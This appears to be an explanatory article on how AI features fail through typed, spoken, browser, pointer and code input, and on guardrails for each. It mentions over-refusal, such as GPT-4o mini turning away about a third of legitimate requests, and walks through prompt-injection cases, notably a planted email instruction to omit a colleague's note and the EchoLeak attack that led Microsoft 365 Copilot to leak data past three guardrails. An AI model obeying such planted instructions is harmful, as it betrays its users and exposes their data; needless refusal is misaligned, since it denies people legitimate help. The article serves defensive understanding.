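# How AI features fail through text, voice, browser, pointer and code input, and how to guard each channel

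## What an input channel is and why it shapes failure

An AI feature is a part of a software product in which a trained model, usually a large language model, works out what someone wants and then answers or acts. One example is an assistant on a shop's website that can look up and cancel orders. An input channel is a route by which information reaches the model: typed text, speech, a web page, a pointer on a screen, or source code. Channels matter for safety because each one drops or distorts different information and lets different people besides the user supply input. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, with a recognisable cause and result. A guardrail is any check, limit or design choice that prevents a failure or reduces its harm.

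### From signal to action

Take one request to the shop's assistant: "cancel the Thursday order". Five steps lie between the customer and the cancellation.

1. Signal: the customer presses keys, speaks or moves a pointer.
2. Capture: a device and its software record the signal, often at reduced quality.
3. Representation: the software converts the recording into the form that the model takes as input. For a language model that means tokens, small units that often correspond to pieces of words.
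4. Interpretation: the model settles what the input means and what to do about it.
5. Action: the software carries out the model's choice, here by changing a record in the shop's database.

The last step requires an exact value. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* includes a sample support agent with a cancel_order tool, whose only input is an order number. Before the agent can call that tool, "Thursday" has to become a number such as 123. How much information the model has for that conversion depends on the channel.

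Typing loses the least information. The model receives the customer's exact characters, including spelling mistakes, but little else. The text carries no tone of voice and doesn't show which order the customer was looking at.

A spoken request can reach the model as text or as audio. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes a chained pipeline, in which speech recognition transcribes the speech and a text model reads only the transcript, and sessions in which one model takes in the audio directly. In the chained design, if the recogniser writes "Tuesday" when the speaker named another day, the text model receives a well-formed sentence with the wrong day in it. Direct audio keeps more of the original request, but not everything. According to Google's *Audio understanding*, Gemini models get 32 tokens for each second of sound, after the service reduces the recording to 16 kilobits per second and merges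 its separate tracks into one. If a call centre records customer and clerk on different tracks, that separation is lost before the model starts work.

With a pointer, the customer might hover over a row in a list of orders and say "cancel this". The word "this" means little without the pointer's position and whatever is under it. *Reimagining the mouse pointer for the AI era* (Baranes and Marchant, 2026) presents an experimental Google DeepMind pointer that collects the visual and semantic context around it, so that users can say "this" or "that" instead of giving a long description. When a model operates the computer itself, the pointer's position and the picture of the screen can arrive separately. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model receives the cursor position as text coordinates and a screenshot as an image, and has to relate the two.

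The order may also be on a web page read by a browser agent, an AI system that reads pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from a program, gives the model a text outline of the page by default. The outline comes from the accessibility tree, the structured description that browsers build for screen readers. Playwright's *Snapshots* shows that each element in the outline has a role, usually a name, and a short reference such as e10, which the model passes back to click the element. Each reference identifies exactly one element, but it expires when the page changes, and the tool then returns an error. The outline omits anything the page's author failed to label. Playwright's *Vision Mode* gives the example of a gear icon with no accessible name, which the model can click only by using a screenshot to estimate the icon's coordinates. Charts,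 maps and drawing surfaces also require screenshots and estimated coordinates.

In code, the request becomes a call to cancel_order with the number 123. The call specifies exactly which order to cancel but doesn't show whether 123 was the Thursday order. A model that reads a whole program gets exact instructions like this mixed with comments that programmers wrote for each other, all as text.

### Four questions to ask of a channel

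You can predict many of a feature's failures by asking what is lost when its input is captured, what is ambiguous in the part that survives, who else can write to the channel, and whether the user can see an error before it takes effect. The answers differ considerably from channel to channel.

Losses in capture are easy to overlook because the user still sees the screen at full resolution. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, a guide to the command-line version of its Claude model, a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screen of 3456 by 2234 pixels reaches the model at about 1372 by 887, or roughly one pixel for every six. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox that is 16 pixels wide on a 4K display but about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 screenshot, so clicks aimed at it may land beside it.

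An input can be ambiguous even when the system captures it perfectly. "The Thursday order" could mean the one the customer placed on Thursday or the one due to arrive then, and there may be two of either. On-screen instructions can be ambiguous too. Anthropic says "click Submit" can lead to a click on the wrong element when a page has several submit-like buttons, and suggests naming the button's colour and position.

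Channels also differ in who else can write to them. A text box mostly carries the customer's own words, plus whatever the customer pastes in. A microphone picks up everyone in the room and the television. A web page carries the words of its owner, its advertisers and anybody who left a review, and a code project may have hundreds of contributors. Suppose a delivery note on the order page contains the sentence "cancel the Thursday order". A browser agent that reads the page receives the same words that the customer might have typed. The right response depends on who wrote the note, which the agent can't tell from the words alone.

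Whether the user can catch an error in time depends partly on design. web.dev's *Design AI user experiences*, guidance for web developers, recommends that a support agent state which order it thinks the customer means, then summarise any refund, return or change of address and ask for confirmation before proceeding. The customer can check a summary on a screen at a glance, but has to listen to all of a spoken one and remember it. A spoken confirmation can also be wrong about what the software did, which is why OpenAI tells developers who test a booking assistant to check the saved appointment as well as listen to the confirmation.

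### Honest errors, attacks and bad reasoning

An AI feature can make the same wrong cancellation because it misheard a day or because a stranger planted an instruction where the model would read it. The guidance on web.dev lists both unclear requests and attempts to compromise the system among the risks of free-form input. Honest errors and attacks need different tests. A tester can estimate the rate of honest errors from a sample of ordinary requests. But an attacker searches for a wording that works and then repeats it, so a low error rate on ordinary requests is little evidence of safety under attack. The best-known attack on language models is prompt injection, in which the model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as data.

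A failure of input also differs from a failure of reasoning on correct input. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) separates the two for speech. It compares speech models, which take audio directly, with pipelines in which the recogniser Whisper passes a transcript to the same language model that the speech model contains. In one test, the speech model Ultravox and its matching pipeline sorted news items into four topics. When both got an item wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and 81% of these joint errors occurred despite a correct transcription. Stories about technology companies, for example, ended up under business, which a better microphone would not have prevented. On a different task, both systems mistook "mountie" for "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and both answered New York instead of Toronto.

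The mix of failures varies with the task. When the systems judged whether a text was positive or negative, 66% of the shared errors involved a damaged transcript, since losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning. Billa's recordings for these tasks were clean computer-generated speech, so input failures would presumably make up a larger share in real rooms.

To tell an input failure from a model failure, someone has to look at the representation the model received. If the transcript has "Thursday" and the assistant cancels Tuesday's order, speech recognition is not at fault. An input failure is also easy to mistake for a model failure. Anthropic gives the example of operating-system drop-down menus, which don't appear in a screenshot of the browser page. The model can seem bad at the task when its input never included the menu it needs. Anthropic advises logging the full transcripts and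 drawing the model's predicted clicks over the screenshots.

### Where a guardrail can stand

An input filter inspects content before the model acts on it, while an action gate inspects or blocks what the model is about to do. In OpenAI's documentation, a sample filter rejects requests for help with maths homework before the main support agent runs. A sample gate uses a setting on the cancel_order tool to pause the run before every cancellation. The run records the pending call and resumes from the same point once the application has approved or rejected it.

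Each guard's position on the path determines what it can catch. If speech recognition has turned Thursday into Tuesday, a filter on the transcript will let the request through because it looks ordinary. A gate that asks "Cancel order 123, two lamps, arriving Tuesday?" gives the customer a chance to object, but it has to show enough detail for the customer to notice the mistake. OpenAI's sample code prints only the name of the tool and then approves the call automatically, which is fine for demonstrating the mechanism but wouldn't protect customers in a real shop.

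Filters can act early, before the model runs up costs or reads something harmful. OpenAI notes that developers can save time by running a filter alongside the main model, but the model may then start work that the filter rejects. Filters can also miss some inputs. In OpenAI's software, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so they don't check a web page that a later agent fetches. OpenAI therefore recommends putting checks next to the tool that has the side effect. A check attached to a tool can inspect both the instructions sent to it and the results it returns.

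Anthropic's system for controlling a desktop also combines the two. Claude flags possible prompt injection on the screen, and it can control only the apps the user has approved for the session. Approval covers a whole app, so it would not by itself stop a wrong click inside an approved one.

### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

Any guardrail that raises alarms can miss a harmful input or flag a harmless one. Suppose the shop's filter checks 1,000 messages, and 20 of them are attempts to cancel somebody else's order.

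| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No problem | 25 | 955 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The 25 alarms on harmless messages are false positives, and the 5 attempts that raised no alarm are false negatives. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which here is 15 / (15 + 25), or 37.5%. Recall is the share of real problems that the filter finds, which here is 15 / (15 + 5), or 75%.

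Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The filter is right about 970 messages out of 1,000, or 97%, but a filter that never raised an alarm would score 98%. Google warns developers that accuracy can mislead in this way when the thing they are looking for is rare. Many filters produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the alarm goes off. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false alarm only makes a customer confirm a request, the shop can tolerate quite a few of them, at least until customers stop reading the question.

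### Whether the channel will go on mattering

One serious objection to sorting failures by channel is that many current models process text, images and sound in one network. If the same network interprets every request, however it arrives, the differences between channels might fade as models improve, and a catalogue of channel-specific failures would record temporary weaknesses.

*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models that did worse on spoken questions than on typed ones, and on training that narrowed the gap. After training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.8% on speech and 78.6% on text, and Phi-4-MM scored 79.8% and 83.8%. Both still did better on text, though their speech scores were now slightly higher than their text scores had been before training.

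van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, looked at written questions that a model can receive as text, as a picture of the text, or as a mixture. They tested 15 models and, for their main comparison, kept only the questions that a model had transcribed perfectly from the picture, which rules out misreading as the explanation. No model was fully consistent. The share of questions with the same answer in all three formats ran from 6.6% to 90.7%, with GPT-5-mini at the top. Of the questions that GPT-5-mini could solve in at least one format, it failed 8.7% in another. Yet the larger members of a model family did much better than the smaller ones: InternVL3 went from 32.9% to 78.4% between its 2-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions. That is the pattern one would expect if the doubt were right, though it does not show that the gap ever reaches zero.

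Two input channels can run through the same network and still lead to different answers inside it. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave three models the same multiple-choice questions as sound and as images. In each model, they found a small part of the internal state from which they could read the answer the model was about to give. The two answers diverged when they disturbed that part for only one channel, but mostly still agreed when they applied the same disturbance to both. This experiment shows one way to cause disagreement, but disagreement may arise differently in normal use.

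Noise hurts some designs more than others. Billa added a babble of voices as loud as the speaker to a test of judging whether texts were positive or negative. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which takes audio directly, went from 2 points ahead of a Whisper pipeline to 5.6 points behind it. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an older model, and newer ones may well handle noise better.

The doubt is strongest about interpretation. Capture happens before the model receives any input, so better reasoning cannot restore a menu missing from a screenshot, although a stronger model may notice the gap and try the keyboard. Capture is also improving. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 3.75 megapixels, compared with 1.15 for the 4.6 models. Better models do not change who can write to a channel. They might get better at telling a page's owner from a stranger who left a comment there, but only tests against real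 attacks can show how much better.

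## Typed text, from unclear requests to hidden instructions

Little is lost when a system captures typed text, so failures usually begin when the text leaves something out or when someone other than the user wrote it. A chat assistant that only collects a delivery date mainly has trouble with missing details. An assistant that summarises an inbox also has to read text from strangers, some of whom may want to influence what it does.

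### What a text box lets in

If a shop uses a date picker to ask for a delivery date after checkout, the customer can only choose a day on which the shop can deliver, so the software receives one valid date. A chat assistant doing a similar job can receive a request that has nothing to do with delivery. In an example from Thought Eddies' *Chatbots are not input validation*, an assistant offers three delivery speeds, an imaginary customer replies by asking for a short Python program, and the assistant writes it.

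A cooperative customer can cause trouble too. On a Monday, "next Thursday" may mean in three days or in ten. "03/04" means 3 April to a British customer and March 4 to an American one. The message "Thursday, and send the lamp to my office, and can I return the other one?" contains three requests, only one of which this assistant can carry out. If it replies "All done", the customer will reasonably expect the lamp to arrive at the office.

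A developer can keep the text box and have the model turn each message into a date in a fixed format, which ordinary code then checks against the delivery calendar. The code will reject 31 February and any day when the van doesn't run, but it can't determine which of two available Thursdays the customer wanted. Another option is to show the date picker inside the chat. Thought Eddies points out that the text box is still there underneath, so the customer can ignore the picker and type anything. Removing the box would make the customer use the picker, but would leave nowhere to write that the doorbell is broken. A notes field that only the driver reads would solve that without a model.

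### Requests outside the task

Some companies' chatbots have publicly gone along with off-task requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that in January 2024 the parcel company DPD's chatbot wrote a poem about its own uselessness and told a customer that it worked for the worst delivery firm in the world. According to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, the startup Sierra apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got a shopping chatbot built on Sierra's software to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany.

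The usual guardrail is a standing instruction that defines the model's job and what it should refuse. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. The researchers set up each model as 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each assistant received questions related to its job and 3,351 unrelated factual quiz questions. The researchers then had another model disguise the quiz questions as requests related to the job. These are some of the English results for commercial models of the time.

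| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-task requests refused | Disguised off-task requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o mini turned away about a third of the people it was supposed to help, which makes its apparent safety misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly all the plain quiz questions but refused most of the disguised ones, so a developer who tested only one kind would have misjudged it. Quiz questions are also harmless, so a model that answers one may still follow its more serious rules, although Lei and colleagues treat answering as a warning sign.

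Having a model rewrite each message in its shortest form before responding can help, because this tends to strip away the disguise. When Lei and colleagues tried it, GPT-5's refusals of disguised requests rose from 63.4% to 74.5%. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite they rose from 37.3% to 70.6%, but it also accepted fewer proper requests, 81.9% instead of 96.7%. After Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered one disguised request, its refusal rate for further ones dropped from 68.9% to 2.8%. Starting a fresh conversation after an off-task exchange therefore seems sensible, though Lei and colleagues didn't test that.

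### When the details arrive late

A request is underspecified when it leaves open something the system needs to do what the person wants. It may be ambiguous, with wording that allows several readings, such as "next Thursday", or it may lack a detail, as when a customer writes "send it when it's ready" and forgets to mention a holiday.

People often find out what they should have specified only when they see the answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. It analyses 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information, most often a limit on time, place or population. The sample is small and includes only reworded questions, so it doesn't show how common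 the problem is.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how well language models perform when details arrive one at a time. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and calling software tools, and split each into pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added one detail. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the tested models also received the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces as a list in one message. With 15 models and ten runs of each combination, the study produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

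Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction arrived over several turns than when it came whole. The list version kept about 95% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell further than average on the tool-calling task, scoring 97.8 with the original instruction, 98.1 with the list, and 36.3 over several turns. Two turns were enough to cause a drop in the two models that Laban and Hayashi tested for it.

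Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' good runs, at the 90th percentile, were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between a good run and a bad run on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi trace this to models that answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then stick to their earlier answers when the real details arrive. A delivery assistant would fail in the same way if it chose a van slot after "Thursday, please" and then tried to patch the booking when the customer added that the parcel was going to an office that closes at four.

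*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users were unusually passive, because they never corrected a model's wrong assumption. A real customer who reads "booked for your home address" would probably protest. Laban and Hayashi had instead expected the simulation to understate failures, because every simulated user eventually supplied all the necessary information and real ones may not. Both points can hold, because customers who object will fix some errors, but others will remain when a customer never mentions the office.

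Restating what the user has said so far recovers part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when details arrived turn by turn and 65.3 when every turn also repeated the earlier ones. A single full restatement at the end raised the score to 76.6. Laban and Hayashi call the final restatement unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. A booking assistant, however, can restate the details just before it books. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given only the list of details, which suggests passing the collected details to a fresh run of the model without the earlier conversation. Neither method supplies details that the customer never gave.

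Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised a small Llama model's score from 44.7% to 71.7% on instructions revealed over several turns, partly by training it on examples of waiting to answer until the user had given the details.

### Asking, guessing and showing the guess

An assistant that notices a gap in a request can ask about it, guess silently, or guess and show the customer the result. The best choice depends on the cost of mistakes and questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong delivery date costs the shop $12 for a second trip. A question costs $0.50 in the customer's time and abandoned orders, and one question in ten doesn't settle the date, so the assistant guesses anyway. Showing the guessed date costs $0.05 in reading time. Customers notice 80% of wrong dates, and each correction costs $0.50.

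| Policy | "Next Thursday", guess wrong 20% of the time | "Thursday", guess wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | $2.40 | $0.24 |
| Guess and show the date | $0.61 | $0.11 |
| Ask first | $0.74 | $0.52 |

If a guess has probability p of being wrong and a wrong guess costs L, guessing silently costs pL on average. If a question costs c and a share f of questions fail, asking costs c + fpL on average. Asking is cheaper when p is greater than c / ((1 − f)L), which here is about 4.6%. If a wrong date would ruin $500 worth of fresh flowers, the threshold falls to about 0.11%.

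Showing the date is the best option in both columns, but only because customers notice 80% of the wrong dates. If they noticed only half, the cost for "next Thursday" would rise to $1.30, and asking first would be better. A question is useful only if the answer can change what happens, a condition that *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) includes in its account of good questions. If the van visits the customer's street only once a fortnight, for example, both readings of "next Thursday" may lead to the same delivery.

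Left to themselves, models rarely ask users to clarify ambiguous questions, even when they can recognise the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When told only to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers. However, the models were also poor at recognising clear questions, so an assistant that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would often have asked users to clarify questions that were already clear.

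Newer agents still rarely ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, in four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's input and runs its tools. Each of 48 tasks had a complete version and six versions that blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints, for a total of 20,160 runs. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw, so a developer can evidently change how often an agent asks without changing the model.

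Missing constraints did the most hidden damage. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete instructions. With the constraints removed, they finished the work in 77.5% of runs but broke at least one of the intended rules every time, so none counted as a success. The scoring partly explains that zero, since the agents could learn the unstated rules only by asking. But an agent without a goal tends to get stuck, which exposes the gap, while an agent that doesn't know about a prohibition carries on. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were. A shop therefore has to ask in the form whether the customer's building refuses parcels before nine, because it can't rely on the assistant to ask.

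High stakes don't seem to make agents cautious enough either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of system-administration tasks and found that an unclear target was the main reason they acted on the wrong thing. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect on their behaviour, although an agent should ask sooner when the possible loss is larger.

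Prompting a model to ask more clarifying questions is a crude fix. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering about 84% of the time across vague and clear ones. Even so, a model can misjudge its own uncertainty. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes models that lacked the knowledge to answer but attributed their uncertainty to an ambiguity that didn't exist, which may leave the user trying to resolve it.

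Stating an assumption does not reliably replace asking a question. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, research agents that stated an assumption and continued lost more answer quality in three of four conditions than agents that noticed nothing, though the requests that prompted a stated assumption may have been harder. Users can also easily overlook an assumption in a long report, but not one shown on a confirmation button, such as "Thursday 17 December".

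For something as narrow as dates, a developer needn't leave the decision to the model. Ordinary code can recognise "next" followed by a weekday, work out both possible dates and show a button for each. Ambiguities that nobody anticipated still depend on the model's judgement.

### An inbox with a stranger's instruction in it

An inbox assistant reads whatever anyone sends, whereas the delivery assistant reads only what its customer types. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three unread emails: a colleague's note about a meeting, a newsletter, and a message from an unknown sender. The unknown sender has included a sentence asking any AI system that reads the message to leave the colleague's note out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user misses the meeting and has no reason to suspect why.

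This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the instruction in material that the model reads during its task, such as a web page. In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. A direct attacker can usually reach only what they could already reach as a user, so the harm falls mostly on the company that runs the chatbot. An indirect attacker uses somebody else's access, so the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* counts organisations whose assistants can use email, files and calendars among those at risk.

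The attack works because the software joins the emails it fetches to the developer's instructions and the user's request in one long text, then converts that text into a single sequence of tokens. The markers that show where each part begins become tokens too. The model uses this sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats this until the summary is complete.

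The model processes commands and data in the same calculation, with no separate component for each. The developer's instruction to summarise has an effect because training has made the model likely to continue an instruction with text that carries it out. A sentence in an email can influence the next token in the same way. Training also makes the model tend to give weight to the markers, but other features of the text can override that tendency.

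In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for signs of this inside models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different markers, such as those for a user's message and for a tool's output, and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. Yet when the researchers placed text written in a user's style inside the markers for tool output, the classifier mostly identified it as a user's message. In one model, it assigned 87.6% probability to "user" and 9.3% to "tool". Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded more often when the model's internal state showed this confusion more strongly.

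### Where the comparison with SQL injection helps

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A poorly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's entry into it, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can change what the command does. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot and the database treats anything put in the slot as a value, even if it contains SQL.

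The comparison helps developers see that any place where software pastes outside text into a prompt is a possible point of attack. The underlying fault is older than either technology. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so people could operate the network by whistling into the phone. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

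In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A database handles commands and values differently, while a language model only predicts the next token, so any text it receives can influence its output. An inbox assistant also has to understand the requests in an email, such as "please send the figures by Friday", because they belong in the summary. Deleting everything that looks like an instruction would ruin the feature, and if known attack phrases are blocked, attackers can reword them in endless ways.

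David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker doesn't have. If the model is inherently confusable, developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the assistant can do while it reads strangers' text. The worry is that they will adopt the technology without these limits, just as many websites adopted SQL before they had defences against injection. It took about a decade of breaches to change the defaults for SQL.

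### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data through it by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak*. The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When an employee later asked Copilot a work question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions then led Copilot to put confidential details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software automatically contacted that address to load an image. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

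The attack got past three of Copilot's guardrails. A classifier screened incoming text for injection attempts, but it missed instructions worded as a normal request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it didn't recognise every form of link. A browser rule limited the sites from which the page could load content, but one of the permitted sites could forward the page's request elsewhere. None of these guardrails tracked whether an outsider's email had shaped an answer containing internal data.

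According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the flaw exposed anything in the model's context, including the chat history and files Copilot had fetched. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June, and confirmed that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product was open to such an attack, but not that criminals had learned to carry one out.

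### Marking text and ranking its sources

Reddy and Gujral recommend marking text from outside the organisation with tags and telling the model never to follow commands between them. This takes little effort, and David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. But Ye and colleagues' results show that the style of the text can influence the model more than the tags do. An attacker can also mislead the model by simply stating in an email who is speaking.

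Model developers go further and train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat text from tools, such as fetched emails, as information rather than instructions. Ye and colleagues found that most of the models they tested almost never followed planted instructions of a familiar kind, but an unfamiliar kind succeeded more than half the time. They conclude that the models had learned to recognise known attacks more than to track the source of text. Recognising known attacks still stops a good deal of unsophisticated abuse, but Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that no general safeguard is possible with today's models.

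Even a perfect ranking would not settle every case. An email that falsely announces a new meeting time contains no instruction, so an assistant that obeys only its user will still put the false time in the summary. Users can also give a message their own authority, for example by typing "do what Anna's email asks". The assistant then needs to determine whether Anna really sent it.

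## Speech transcription that invents sentences

Speech recognisers sometimes write whole sentences that nobody spoke, even when no one has tried to plant false text. This is a form of hallucination, or output with no basis in the input. It differs from writing "Tuesday" for "Thursday", an error based on a sound the speaker made. An assistant that reads only the transcript treats the invented sentence as the customer's own words.

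### Careless Whisper

OpenAI released the speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the version OpenAI offered in spring 2023. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The 437 speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales or described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and compared Whisper's output with human transcripts.

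They ran the segments through Whisper in April and again in May, because invented text tended to change between runs while correctly transcribed words stayed the same. In one segment the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript adds softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript adds something dipped in egg wash. A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the human version. Manual review then confirmed invented text in 187 of them, or 1.4% of all segments. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses text that Whisper invented identically both times.

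Over the two runs, the 187 segments produced 312 faulty transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of these as harmful, and some fell into more than one group.

| Harm | Share of faulty transcripts | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 19% | Physical violence or death, sexual innuendo, demographic stereotypes |
| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Made-up names or places, relationships, health conditions |
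| False authority | 8% | The language of YouTubers or newscasters, thanks to viewers, website links |

When one speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings to the transcript. In a court or medical record, an invented sentence like this could be attributed to the speaker.

An invention rate of about 1% per segment adds up over a long conversation. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* points out that an interview of 100 segments would have about a 37% chance of containing no invented text. At the measured rate of 1.4%, the chance is about 24% if each segment fails independently.

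Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background. They suspected that pauses contributed, since 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, against 15% for the control group. But segments with inventions had only slightly more silence than other segments from the same group, 42.4% against 40.6% among speakers with aphasia. Pauses therefore seem to explain part of the problem. A statistical model also linked inventions to segments with more words, with some weaker evidence that aphasia mattered separately.

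Whisper had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favoured the competitors, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed. Other companies' recognisers showed the same fault in later tests.

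### Why silence turns into words

Whisper has an encoder, which converts up to 30 seconds of sound into a numerical description, and a decoder, which writes the transcript. The decoder is in effect a language model that also takes the encoder's description as input.

An AphasiaBank speaker said "Cinderella danced with the prince and" then trailed off. Whisper's transcript continued "Thank you for watching!" The sound ruled out nearly every wrong word while the speaker was talking but very little during the pause, so the next token depended mainly on what tends to follow such text in the training data. To write nothing more, the decoder has to choose the token that ends the transcript. Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that the decoder is worst at this because its training consisted of writing fluent text.

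Newer recognisers can inherit the weakness. Developers often train them on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the obvious inventions. The filtering also removes nearly all the examples in which the correct transcript is blank.

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (*Calm-Whisper*, 2025) traced much of the problem to a few of the decoder's attention heads, the components that relate each token to the ones before it. They switched off the 20 heads one at a time and found that 3 of them accounted for over 75% of the invented text on a collection of recordings without speech.

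In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper various sounds without speech and found that it frequently invented certain phrases. They listed 30,407 phrases and selected 294 for a "bag of hallucinations". A typical one is "Thank you for watching", which probably comes from the text that accompanies YouTube videos. Zolkepli gives examples of Whisper doing this in other languages, including the Malay for "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued".

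### What word error rate leaves out

Developers usually compare recognisers by their word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra one. Suppose a doctor dictates a 200-word note that includes "give fifteen milligrams", and the recogniser writes "fifty". That is one substitution in 200 words, a word error rate of 0.5%, but the dose has more than tripled. A second recogniser gets the dose right but writes "a" instead of "the" six times, so its word error rate is 3%. The measure ignores how much each word contributes to understanding, which *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a study of live captioning, calls a key problem.

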